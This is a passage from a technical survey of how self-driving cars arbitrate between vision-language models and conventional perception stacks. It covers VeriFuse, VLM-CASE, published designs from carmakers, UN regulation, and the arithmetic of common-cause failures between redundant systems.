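| Car and roadside unit | SELECT, REFINE | Keep the car's original box |
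| Roadside unit only | SELECT, REFINE, REJECT | Keep the roadside box if its confidence score is at least 0.62, otherwise drop it |

A conventional program enforces these limits. In one published example, the VLM's answer rejected an object that the car had detected, so the program discarded the answer and restored the detection. An instruction in the prompt would have been weaker protection because the VLM might not have followed it.

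REFINE is restricted too. The VLM names a box, gives a reason from a fixed list, such as a misplaced centre, and picks a correction from another fixed list. The program then calculates the new box, so the VLM doesn't write coordinates. The new centre must be within 0.75 metres of the original centre if the box came from the car, or 1.5 metres if it came from the roadside unit. The program always measures from the original, so a series of small changes can't add up to a large one. The VLM then checks the result once and either accepts it or triggers the fallback.

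The fallback also applies if the VLM's answer is invalid, if the data from the car and the roadside unit are more than 300 milliseconds apart, or if there is too little sensor evidence to judge.

The expected-cost argument supports treating the two detectors differently. On its own, the roadside detector reported 2.18 false objects per frame, compared with 0.37 for the car's detector. Roadside reports are therefore probably less likely to be real, which strengthens the case for letting a model dismiss some of them. But the roadside detector is most valuable when it detects something the car can't, and those are the objects the VLM is allowed to delete.

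The limits on movement don't rule out a dismissal in practice either. Shifting a car ahead by 0.75 metres along the road is a small change compared with the 17.9 metres at which the fallback in the earlier example had to brake from 50 km/h on a dry road. But a sideways shift of the same size could move a car that slightly blocks the lane out of the planned path.

### How well VeriFuse worked

Lin and colleagues tested VeriFuse on 544 recorded frames. It reported 0.79 false objects per frame, compared with 0.87 to 5.60 for conventional ways of combining the two lists of boxes. It also scored higher than these methods on detection and box placement. The car's detector alone reported fewer false objects than VeriFuse, but it found fewer real ones.

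The most informative tests changed one part of the system at a time. In one of them, every method chose from the same candidates, with REFINE switched off. The VLM picked a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 for 83.6% of the real objects, compared with 73.5% for a learned selector and 59.8% for always taking the candidate with the highest confidence score. The learned selector used only confidence scores and box geometry, whereas the VLM also had lidar and camera evidence. Part of the VLM's advantage may come from this extra information, and a small specialised network with the same evidence might do as well.

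Another test used real objects for which none of the initial candidates reached an IoU of 0.5. VeriFuse recovered 54.8% of them. When the VLM itself had to write the seven numbers that define a box, it recovered 9.1%, and its boxes were slightly worse on average than the originals. This is strong evidence against having the VLM write coordinates. But a fixed expansion of the candidate set recovered 42.1%, so much of the improvement came from offering more boxes.

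Lin and colleagues don't report how often the VLM rejected a real object, and neither test shows it. The VLM failed to choose a good box for 16.4% of real objects, and it may have rejected some of these. Without the rate of wrong rejections, nobody can check VeriFuse against a limit such as 1 in 10,000. The test also covered only cars, so it doesn't show how VeriFuse would treat a pedestrian who is visible only to the roadside unit.

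VeriFuse takes an average of 1,115 milliseconds from detection to answer, which Lin and colleagues consider too slow for strict real-time control. In their delay test, the system still did slightly better than the car's detector alone when the roadside data was 300 milliseconds old, but fell back to the car's own detections at 500 milliseconds. The test changed only the age of the roadside data and kept the car's observations fixed, so it doesn't show what happens when the whole answer arrives a second late.

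VeriFuse would not help with either of the original problem cases. The VLM can't remove the plastic bag if the car's own detector reports it, and can't add the fire because every box in the output must start from a box that one of the detectors supplied.

### VLM-CASE

A general model can also affect how a machine moves without adding or removing any objects. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) compares ways of connecting language models to physical systems. It finds that letting the model adjust a certified controller's settings within explicit limits gives the best balance between guarantees and capability.

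Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, applied this idea to bad weather in July 2026. Every two seconds, a VLM looks at the image from the front camera and chooses four labels:

- The road surface is dry, wet or covered in snow.
- The weather is clear, heavy rain or dense fog.
- The time is day or night.
- Artificial lighting is absent, partial or strong.

A fixed table converts the road surface label into a friction coefficient *μ*, which is 0.8 for dry roads, 0.4 for wet ones and 0.2 for snow. The other labels determine a visibility score between 0 and 1. The VLM influences the car only through these two numbers.

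The numbers set the boundaries of a safety envelope, the set of steering and acceleration commands that the controller may use. One constraint is that √(*a*ₓ² + *a*ᵧ²) ≤ *μg*, where *a*ₓ is the acceleration or braking along the road, *a*ᵧ is the sideways acceleration in a bend, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Braking and steering share the same grip, so a car that brakes hard in a bend has less left for turning. A change from "dry" to "snow" cuts the available grip to a quarter. This increases the braking distance at 50 km/h from about 12 metres to 49 and halves the highest speed at which the car can take a given bend.

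A second constraint sets the gap to the vehicle ahead using responsibility-sensitive safety, a formal model that calculates safe distances from worst-case assumptions about how vehicles accelerate and brake. Yang and colleagues add an extra margin that grows as visibility falls. A third constraint keeps the car from drifting out of its lane. Within these boundaries, a conventional controller chooses the steering and acceleration 20 times a second without waiting for the VLM.

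In simulation, a car had to follow another vehicle and stop safely when that vehicle braked hard. Each controller attempted this 54 times, split equally among a dry road, a wet road on a rainy night, and snow.

| Controller | All runs | Dry | Wet | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety envelope | 51.9% | 100% | 50.0% | 5.6% |
| VLM adjusts the controller, no envelope | 75.9% | 100% | 77.8% | 50.0% |
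| Envelope fixed for good conditions | 81.5% | 100% | 94.4% | 50.0% |
| VLM-CASE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The comparison with the fixed envelope is the most useful, because the two systems differ only in whether the VLM updates the numbers. The difference was one run out of 18 on the wet road and nine on snow. The fixed envelope assumed dry grip, so the car braked and steered too hard and left its lane. The comparison with the earlier VLM controller is less fair, because Yang and colleagues had to add a basic steering system to it, and most of its failures involved leaving the lane.

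VLM-CASE also avoided unnecessary caution. In a test of steady driving behind another car, it kept an average gap of 24 metres on a clear day and 48 metres on an unlit night. The earlier VLM controller kept about 51 metres in every condition. On snow with no vehicle ahead, VLM-CASE slowed for bends and completed all 18 runs, while the fixed envelope completed six.

The formal guarantee holds only if the labels are right. After fine-tuning, the VLM got all four labels right on 98.3% of 1,056 test images, up from 42.5%. It misjudged the road surface in about six images. The test images came from the same simulator as the training images, so accuracy on real roads could be considerably lower. Yang and colleagues didn't test what happens when the VLM gives a wrong label.

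The fixed-envelope results suggest how a car could perform if its VLM mistook snow for a dry road. It would have the same limits as the fixed envelope, which failed half of its braking runs on snow. If the car would otherwise have assumed good conditions, this error is a missed override, and the car is no worse off than without a VLM. If it would otherwise have assumed snow, the same error is a wrongful dismissal. An engineer who wants the VLM only to add caution therefore has to compare its labels with what the controller would otherwise assume.

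The car could also apply the asymmetric rule over time by tightening its limits as soon as the VLM reports snow, and relaxing them only when the VLM stops reporting snow and a separate measurement shows that grip has recovered. Yang and colleagues explain that existing software can estimate friction accurately from how the wheels and the car respond. But it measures the surface the car is already on, so it could confirm that the snow has ended but not detect an icy patch ahead.

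## Who has the last word in cars on the road today?

Companies that put self-driving software on public roads disclose far less about their arbitration rules than VeriFuse and VLM-CASE do. Most of what they have disclosed is in keynotes, blog posts and slides, which describe the general arrangement but seldom give the thresholds. In most of these designs, a learned model proposes a path for the car. The companies differ over what can reject that path and what drives the car afterwards.

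### Two driving systems in one Mercedes-Benz

The Mercedes-Benz CLA carries two complete driving systems and can switch between them. The chipmaker NVIDIA developed the software with Mercedes-Benz, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained the arrangement in January 2026 (Rev transcript, *NVIDIA at CES 2026*).

One system uses Alpamayo, a VLA that takes camera images and produces a planned path, with an explanation of what it is about to do and why. NVIDIA trained it on human driving and on simulated scenes. A conventional control layer then follows the path, according to Techtime's *NVIDIA’s Driving Model Poses a Challenge to Mobileye*. The other system is a conventional stack that took NVIDIA six or seven years to build. Huang called it "fully traceable", and NVIDIA describes it as safety-certified.

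Huang said the car keeps a conventional stack alongside Alpamayo because "nobody knows until you drive it forever that it's going to be perfectly safe". A component he called a "policy and safety evaluator" selects which system drives. If the evaluator is confident that Alpamayo can handle the situation safely, Alpamayo drives. Otherwise the car falls back to the conventional stack, which Huang described as a "simpler, safer guardrail system".

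This looks like a Simplex system with the conventional stack as the fallback. But a Simplex monitor switches at a calculated limit, and Huang mentioned only confidence. His account fits an evaluator that compares each path with the conventional stack's list of obstacles, but it also fits one that only estimates how well Alpamayo usually copes with similar roads. Suppose Alpamayo mistakes a rock for a plastic bag and plans to drive over it. The first evaluator would reject the plan, while the second might let the car hit the rock.

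The burning vehicle could cause the opposite problem. NVIDIA promotes Alpamayo for rare situations that call for reasoning, which are also where an evaluator has least reason to be confident. Alpamayo might correctly plan to turn back, but the evaluator might then hand control to a conventional stack that reports an empty lane. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to distinguish an unfamiliar scene from an unsafe plan.

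Neither Huang nor NVIDIA's product page explains what the evaluator measures, how often it switches, or how NVIDIA tested it. Huang did say every line of code in the car was safety certified. The certificates listed in NVIDIA's safety report, which appears to predate Alpamayo's launch, cover the company's operating system, development processes and Orin chip. The chip meets the ASIL D requirements for design faults and the less stringent ASIL B requirements for random hardware faults. As Huang's remark about driving forever implies, certificates like these don't establish that Alpamayo plans good paths.

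### A learned arbitration rule at Waymo

Waymo's cars also use a general model, but it doesn't choose the path by itself. Waymo explained in December 2025 that two parts of its software analyse the scene in parallel. A fast sensor-fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects and a set of embeddings. A slower VLM, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, works from camera images and interprets the scene as a whole. Both feed into a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path.

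In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lanes past it are clear. The encoder can correctly detect that there is room to pass. The VLM recognises the fire and sends the decoder a signal about what the fire means, which can prompt the car to take another route or turn round. The VLM adds information about the hazard, but the decoder still chooses the path.

Waymo calls such signals "hints" in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. The company found VLMs too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial awareness to drive on their own, which agrees with the benchmark results on response times and distances.

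According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo trains the encoder, VLM and decoder together. When the decoder chooses a wrong action in training, the correction adjusts all three, and over many corrections the decoder learns how much to rely on the encoder and on the VLM's hints. This learned rule may work better than anything an engineer could write, but nobody can read it line by line, as they could with the rules in VeriFuse. Waymo also doesn't mention restricting the VLM to adding hazards, so a hint that a cloud is only steam might make the car less cautious.

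A separate validation layer in the car checks every path the decoder produces against physical limits and traffic laws, so the decoder doesn't have the last word either. Waymo describes this layer as a "hard backstop" that acts if a path would break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo hasn't explained whether the car then stops, slows down or tries another path.

This layer is more complicated than the monitors that Slagel and colleagues verified. Waymo says it is AI-based and uses techniques including reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties. A learned checker can probably judge more situations than a formula for stopping distance can, but proving anything about it is harder. The layer may also offer little protection if the VLM misses the fire, because using an empty lane to drive past a burning vehicle doesn't necessarily break a traffic law or put the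 car on course for a collision.

Waymo's cars also run compact "student" models, which learn to reproduce the behaviour of larger "teacher" models. A teacher's ability to recognise a rare scene is therefore only indirect evidence that the car will recognise it.

### Guardrails at GM

GM has settled on a similar compromise. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026), by GM's director of onboard autonomy, describes an architecture in which learned encoders combine the sensor data and a learned component generates the path. Other components convert the encoders' internal representation into tracked objects and maps that engineers can read. The path generator receives both the internal representation and the readable version, so it still has information that the object list leaves out.

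Guardrails then enforce physical limits, safety margins and the boundaries of the drivable space directly on the path. Agarwal argues that guardrails alone would not be enough. They make a car safer when its network goes straight from sensors to steering, but engineers still struggle to find out why the car made a mistake. With readable objects and maps, they can check whether it failed to detect an obstacle or detected it and planned badly.

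Agarwal discusses VLMs mainly as a training aid. They can help the smaller driving software learn to understand scenes without changing the structure of the software in the car. A general model used this way can't override anything on the road. The driving software could still learn the model's mistakes, and these would be harder to trace than a wrong answer from a VLM on board.

The post doesn't specify whether a guardrail rejects a path, adjusts it or switches to another controller. Adjusting a path is risky, because a path that swerves around an obstacle may be safe only if the car follows all of it.

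### Mobileye's rule for three systems

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems to carmakers, has published a much more explicit rule. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, by its chief executive, Shashua, and its technology chief, Shalev-Schwartz, introduces the rule with the example of a car following another vehicle. The camera, radar and lidar systems each indicate whether to brake hard, and the car follows the majority.

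This vote lets two systems dismiss a hazard that the third has detected, which an asymmetric rule would forbid. Suppose each system independently errs 1 time in 1,000, whether or not there is an obstacle. A car that braked whenever any of the three raised an alarm would miss 1 obstacle in a billion, but it would brake needlessly about 3 times in 1,000. With the majority vote, both error rates are about 3 in a million.

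Voting works only for yes-or-no decisions. Mobileye gives the example of three systems that recommend turning left, turning right and going straight on. For such cases, it divides the work differently:

- The Primary is a complete self-driving system that proposes a path.
- The Guardian checks whether that path is valid but doesn't propose one of its own.
- The Fallback is another complete self-driving system with its own path.

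The car follows the Primary's path if the Guardian accepts it, and the Fallback's path otherwise. A single failure can't produce a wrong result. If the Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects its path and the Fallback takes over. If the Guardian wrongly rejects a good path, the Fallback supplies another. If the Fallback is wrong, the car doesn't use it, because the Guardian has accepted the Primary's path.

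A wrong result therefore requires at least two systems to fail. If each fails with probability *ε*, and the failures are independent, the probability of a wrong result is at most 3*ε*² − 2*ε*³, the same as for the majority vote. When *ε* is 1 in 1,000, that is about 3 in a million. The next section covers whether such failures are independent.

The design also reduces the harm from a wrongful veto. Unlike a safety layer that can only order a full stop, Mobileye's Guardian hands control to a system that can keep driving, so the Guardian can be stricter. However, the design requires two complete driving systems and a checker. The rule also does not check the Fallback's path, which the car follows after any veto.

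Mobileye's general model has no part in this rule. Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) describes a vision-language model that gives the planner "structured semantic guidance" but doesn't steer or propose paths. Mobileye wants to keep generative models out of the safety loop. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, gives the example of a police officer who blocks a lane and signals to the car. The fast safety system already avoids hitting the officer, while the slower layer works out that the officer is giving an instruction. The slower layer can then make the car drive more conservatively, avoid overtaking or give way more readily.

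Shashua said that the slow layer could even run on remote computers because it doesn't control the car in real time. Mobileye says this layer's decisions don't affect safety, but that is hard to accept in the case of the burning vehicle. A safety system that only keeps its distance from other road users would let the car drive close to the flames, so the occupants' safety may depend on the slow layer recognising the fire in time.

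### The case for a single learned driver

Tesla and Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software for carmakers, argue that one neural network should handle the whole driving task. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, made this argument in a talk reproduced in CEO Interviews' *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), calling the traditional interface between perception and planning ill-defined and "very lossy".

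The plastic bag example supports Elluswamy's view, and so does the crash in Tempe, where Uber's software kept discarding the woman's earlier positions. A network without hand-built interfaces could in principle have used her steady movement across the road even while its classification of her was uncertain. In a later talk, CEO Interviews' *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy said that information should flow through the whole system without "artificial bottlenecks".

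Elluswamy's other main argument is that engineers can't write down every judgement a good driver makes. In his example, a large puddle covers the car's side of a two-way road. Crossing into the oncoming lane is usually wrong, but here the driver can see far ahead and nobody is coming. Tesla's software steered around the puddle. A fixed rule against entering the oncoming lane would have vetoed that path unless someone had specified in advance how bad a puddle must be to justify an exception. Every checker will wrongly veto some paths, and a company that adds one has to count those errors too.

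A learned driver may also react sooner. In one of Elluswamy's videos, the car ahead spins on a slippery road, hits a barrier and bounces back. The Tesla starts braking, at about 4 m/s², while the other car is still moving out of its lane. Software that brakes only for objects it expects to cross its path might have waited until the car bounced back. Elluswamy also says that a single network responds in a predictable time, whereas software with many branches may not.

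Proponents expect this approach to spread to new places more easily. Elluswamy said that Tesla's first release in China used no Chinese training data. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, makes a similar case in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, objecting to hand-built interfaces and dependence on detailed maps. Sequoia reports that Wayve can adapt its system to new vehicles and cities in weeks.

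A single network can still produce readable outputs. Elluswamy said that engineers can prompt Tesla's network to report traffic lights, road boundaries and other vehicles, or to explain a scene in words. If the car drives towards a closed road, they can check whether the network recognised the closure. But these outputs cannot override the steering and acceleration commands, which alone control the car.

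### What would a separate check add?

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz object that a network trained to imitate people learns what they usually do, even when it is wrong. Most drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping completely, so the network will learn to do the same. Elluswamy would presumably answer that reinforcement learning in Tesla's simulator can reward a full stop, however rare it is among human drivers. But someone would still have to specify the right behaviour, which is the difficulty he wanted to avoid.

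Their other objection concerns a hypothetical car with three sensors, each independently wrong with probability *ε*. Lidar and radar are easy to learn from, but the camera is hard. If engineers train a separate system for each sensor and take a majority vote, the error falls to the order of *ε*². A single network, however, quickly learns to use lidar and radar, after which the camera helps only in the rare examples where those two disagree. Learning to use the camera therefore takes about 1/*ε* times as long, and the error stays near *ε* until the network has done so.

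This result comes from a simplified mathematical example, and better training methods might avoid the problem. It also doesn't apply to Tesla, which, according to the journalist Norihiko Shirouzu, uses cameras as its only onboard sensors. It is more relevant to Wayve, whose software can use several kinds of sensor.

Elluswamy's best evidence is his statement that over more than 10 billion miles, people driving with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software were twice as safe as people driving manually with active safety features. But most cars with FSD have a driver who can correct it, so the figure mainly measures how safe the driver and the software are together. A fair comparison would also need similar roads and conditions in both groups. His videos show what the software can do, but viewers can't tell from them how often it fails.

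The argument about lost information is stronger, and Waymo largely accepts it. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. Waymo therefore lets its software learn how to represent each object. It still has a validation layer check the finished path, because this doesn't limit the information the planner receives. The puddle remains a problem for a crude checker, but a checker can allow an exception when the oncoming lane is clear. Elluswamy's examples are therefore much better evidence against hand-built interfaces than against a final check.

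Even the companies that favour a single network have some redundancy. Tesla's cars have two chips with separate power supplies, each running a copy of the neural networks. The chips cross-check each other, and if one fails, the other can drive. This protects against broken hardware, but two identical networks given the same images would tend to make the same mistakes. Wayve's published diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", although Understanding AI found no details of what it does.

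### Who proposes, who vetoes and who acts last

The table shows how each company has described its software. It leaves out the human driver, who can take over in a car that only assists with driving.

| Company | Proposes the path | Can veto it | Acts last after a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz | Alpamayo, an end-to-end VLA | Policy and safety evaluator | Conventional stack |
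| Waymo | Decoder, using the encoder's output and the VLM's hints | Learned validation layer | Not specified |
| GM | Learned path generator | Guardrails | Not specified |
| Mobileye | Primary | Guardian | Fallback |
| Tesla | Single network | No separate checker described | No separate fallback described |
| Wayve | Single network | Possibly the safety expert subsystem | Not specified |

None of the companies describes a rule that explicitly lets a general model delete an obstacle from a certified stack's list, but Alpamayo may do something equivalent in the Mercedes-Benz. While the evaluator leaves Alpamayo in charge, the car follows its path even if the conventional stack would have braked, unless the evaluator switches because the two disagree. Mobileye gives its VLM the least direct authority of any general model on the road, and where Waymo falls depends on what its decoder has learned.

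### When a driver is watching

The human driver has the last word in most cars on the road today. The Star's *UN* (2024) describes how the driver's duties change with the level of automation. At Level 2, drivers must keep their attention on the traffic. At Level 3, they don't drive while the system is on but must take over when prompted. At Level 4, they don't have to be ready to intervene quickly, at least within limited areas.

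NVIDIA calls its software in the CLA Level 2++, so the driver has to correct any mistake that the evaluator misses. Under NVIDIA's safety report, a Level 2 system must detect a failure and return control to the driver. A Level 3 or 4 system, which drives without supervision, must keep operating safely and reach a "minimal-risk condition", such as a safe stop, by itself.

What an arbitration rule has to do depends on whether the car has a driver. If the evaluator in a Level 2 car can't rely on either driving system, it can alert the driver, although the Tempe crash showed that a driver is an imperfect safeguard too. A driverless car has to choose one of the systems or fall back on a planned stop.

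The companies disagree about how much they can learn from driver assistance. GM plans to build everything from basic assistance to driverless cars on one system, changing the capabilities and safety requirements for each product. Waymo calls it a "false summit" to improve a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone. It argues that people in the car may handle situations that the software would otherwise have to face.

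Tesla offers the largest test of this disagreement. In June 2026, Elluswamy said that 1.3 million vehicles had its supervised software and that its robotaxis were operating without supervision in Austin, Houston and Dallas. In London, Wayve's cars carry passengers for Uber with a licensed driver supervising, according to IoT Insider. Good results from a supervised service are evidence about the software, but they don't show what would have happened without a driver there to intervene.

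### What makers have to show regulators

On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists the new UN Regulation as No. 185. Francois Guichard, secretary of the UNECE working party responsible, expects it to take effect in January 2027 (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). Driver-assistance systems come under separate rules, which the UN adopted in February 2024 (Highways News, *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN*).

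The new rules don't specify which component's decision should prevail. Siddartha Khastgir, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety, describes the regulation as technology neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). A maker could in principle seek approval for a single network, two parallel stacks or a path generator with guardrails, but it would have to provide evidence that the system "poses no unreasonable risk", in UNECE's words.

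The main requirement is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. A companion document, the UN Global Technical Regulation, takes the same approach. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises what the proposal for it asks of manufacturers:

- They must have a safety management system.
- They must test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads.
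- They must show in the safety case that it can safely perform the entire driving task.
- They must monitor the vehicles after release and report on their safety.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the technical regulation doesn't set a single performance figure that every car must reach. Mobileye has argued that regulators should define what counts as a failure and set an acceptable average time between failures, perhaps starting with the human rate.

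Mobileye also explains why this is difficult. Engineers can count perception errors because whether another vehicle is ahead is a matter of fact, but people may disagree about whether the car should have given way. On a residential street lined with parked cars, it would be safest to crawl along in case a child runs out, but that would block traffic. A regulator who sets one limit for both perception errors and driving errors would have to decide how much delay is reasonable.

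*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind BMW's regulatory approval for a Level 3 system. These methods combine engineering risk analysis with statistics to reduce three sources of risk to an acceptable level: hardware and software faults, performance limits, and gaps in the specification. A car that lets a general model influence its path would need evidence on all three. For the Mercedes-Benz design without a supervising driver, that evidence would have to include how often the evaluator accepts Alpamayo's output when it is wrong, and whether the conventional stack can take over in the middle of a manoeuvre.

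Manufacturers must also ensure that vehicles record and store safety-relevant data. If the records include each component's recommendation and the car's actions, they would help investigators establish who or what had final control in a crash. In the months after the vote, officials were still drafting guidance on what evidence manufacturers should supply, and a revised version was due in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

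## Do the two systems fail independently?

Mobileye's estimate of about 3 wrong results in a million assumes that its three systems fail independently, meaning that a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another more likely. Similarly, a general model is a useful check on a perception stack only to the extent that the two make different errors. If the model misses the same hazards as the stack, it adds nothing as a check, even if it does well on everything else.

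### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose two systems each fail once in 1,000 cases, and an accident happens only when both fail at once. If the failures are independent, both fail once in a million cases. Now suppose that 5% of each system's failures come from a cause that makes the other fail too, such as low sun shining into a camera that both use. That cause alone makes both fail once in 20,000 cases, so an accident is about 50 times as likely, although neither system fails more often than before.

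Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* defines it as two or more items failing within a specified time from a single shared cause. The example uses the beta-factor model, which assigns a share *β* of each component's failures to shared causes and treats the rest as independent. If each component fails with probability *p*, both fail with probability of about *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)². The table gives the results when *p* is 1 in 1,000.

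| Failures with a shared cause (*β*) | Both systems fail | Failures of one system that the other covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 98.9% |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 94.9% |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 | 79.9% |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 50.0% |

At a *β* of 5%, the second system still covers about 95% of the first one's failures, so it is still well worth having. But better components help less than they would if failures were independent. Making both systems ten times as reliable would make independent double failures 100 times rarer, but shared ones only ten times rarer. Adding components may not help, because the basic model assumes that a shared cause disables all of them. At the same *β*, Mobileye's 3 wrong results in a million would become about 53.

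Zio (2025) gives the fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant as an example of a common-cause failure, and warns that ignoring such failures means grossly underestimating risk. Under IEC 61508, the generic standard behind ISO 26262, engineers estimate *β* from a checklist about the equipment's design, construction and operation. A checklist can reveal a shared power supply, but it's a poor way to estimate how often two neural networks will miss the same pedestrian.

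### What the two systems may share

The camera is the most obvious part that the two systems share. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of cameras, lidar and radar by origin. Glare can blind a camera without affecting radar, so a stack with radar keeps information that a camera-based general model loses. Faults in calibration or in the software that prepares the data are harder to escape, because they can arise before the car combines its sensor data and then affect every later component. Possenti and colleagues have released 94 routines that add faults to recorded sensor data. Engineers could use them to find which faults make a stack and a general model fail together.

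Poor images seem to affect both kinds of system. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) measured how accurately software labelled the pixels of clean and degraded images and how well VLMs described the same scenes. When the pixel labels got worse, the VLMs tended to leave out more safety-critical objects, although the correlation was only moderate. How often they invented objects had little correlation with label accuracy. A general model may therefore be least able to find the stack's missed objects in the conditions where the stack misses most.

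This weakens the earlier break-even calculation, which assumed independent errors. If a model catches 80% of all hazards but only 40% of those the stack has missed, its break-even false-alarm rate is half what it would be if the errors were independent.

Overlapping training data also makes two systems more likely to fail on the same inputs. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or small photographs. They measured the correlation between the networks' errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means both networks fail on exactly the same images. Training the two networks on separate data instead of the same data lowered the correlation from 0.71 to about 0.58 for letters and from about 0.74 to about 0.65 for photographs. Changing a network's design made almost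 no difference.

In another task, networks given views of three-dimensional digits from different angles had an average correlation of only about 0.25. These networks were far simpler than anything in a car, so the exact numbers matter less than the ranking. Even 0.25 is high for a safety argument. Gottschalk and colleagues show that for rare failures, the chance that both systems fail is about *ρp* + *p*², where *p* is each system's chance of failing and *ρ* is the correlation. If each fails once in 1,000 cases, a *ρ* of 0.25 makes both fail in about one case in 4,000.

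Two systems can also fail together without sharing any parts. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) cites a 1986 study by Knight and Leveson, which found that separately written versions of a program did not fail independently. The accompanying theory is that some inputs are hard for every version.

Fog could cause the two systems to fail together. Suppose 1% of hazards occur in dense fog, where each system misses 10% of them, and neither misses any in clear weather. Each then misses one hazard in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses within the fog are independent, both miss the same 1% of hazards there, or one in 10,000 overall. That is 100 times the rate of one in a million that full independence would predict.

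A shared misunderstanding can be worse. The same paper describes a satellite catalogue whose separate checks all relied on one source and passed the same errors. The catalogue's builders had misread a status such as "docked" as an object's location rather than the event that ended a phase of the flight. Two perception systems could share a mistake like this if, for example, the labelling instructions for both sets of training images never mentioned fire hoses.

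A shared computer is easier to deal with, because engineers can add a second one with its own power supply.

### A checker that depends on the output it checks

A guardrail might measure the distance from a planned path to every object on the stack's list. If the stack has missed a pedestrian, the guardrail can't measure the distance to that person, so it accepts a path straight through them. *Safe Perception* (2022) warns that an undetected object can lead to dangerous driving even when the planning software has its own safety measures. According to *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021), a monitor needs a second source of sensor data to check for missed or falsely detected objects.

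In *Perception Simplex* (2022), the design that Bansal and colleagues later extended, the safety layer's own lidar detector is such a source. The layer also receives the learned driving software's intermediate results and can compare them with the detector's output.

Waymo's and GM's published designs allow for this kind of dependence. Waymo says the decoder that generates the car's path also produces "signals for trajectory validation". A single error in the decoder could therefore affect both the path and some of the evidence used to check it. If the decoder wrongly predicts that a van will stay parked, it might plan a path close in front of the van and also signal that the path is safe. GM's Agarwal writes that the objects and maps decoded from shared encoders "can be leveraged by trajectory generation and guardrails". If the encoders fail to detect an obstacle, it could then be missing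 from the information used both to plan the path and to check it.

Both checks may still be useful. Neither company says that its checks rely only on these outputs, and Waymo's validation layer may have its own access to sensor data. Limits on braking and steering don't require a list of objects. The shared part may also be working when something else fails. If GM's encoders detect the van but the path generator steers too close to it, a guardrail that uses the object list can still reject the path. But without evidence about the overlap, nobody can calculate the risk of an accident by multiplying the path generator's failure rate by its checker's.

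The cars may still be safe. Tsui (2026) reports in *ML at Waymo* that Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. They had 82% to 92% fewer crashes than an average human driver over the same distance, depending on the type of crash. This is much stronger evidence about safety than a diagram, because it includes any crashes that shared failures caused. But it doesn't show how much the validation layer contributed, or how the cars would handle situations too rare to have come up.

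Shared components can also hide errors during testing. Waymo builds its driving software, its simulator and its "Critic", which looks for poor driving in recorded trips, on the same foundation model. If that model has never learned that cars should not drive over fire hoses, the car may drive over one and the Critic may not flag it. Reports from firefighters could still reveal the error, because they don't depend on the model.

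### How often do models make the same mistakes?

VLMs from different companies share many errors. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) asked nine VLMs, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, whether an essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's handlebar, was visible in 452 photographs edited to remove it. All nine got the same 73 images wrong. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such image, given how often each model erred. Human annotators answered correctly 98% of the time.

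Two of the three detectors that Luo and colleagues tested erred in the same direction as the VLMs, reporting the missing part in 74% and 89% of the edited images. The third usually failed to find parts even when they were there. The rates don't show how often a VLM and a detector were wrong about the same image. GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong on 53% of the images and the detector OWLv2 on 74%, so the share on which both were wrong could be anywhere from 27% to 53%.

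The experiment also suggests that one system's errors could spread to the other. After each VLM had answered, the researchers told it that a detector had not found the part and asked it to reconsider. Accuracy was 6 to 30 percentage points higher with this report than without it. The report was always true, but a VLM that follows correct reports will probably follow some wrong ones too. Engineers who want an independent opinion should therefore get the VLM's answer before showing it the stack's.

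Language models share errors on text questions too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

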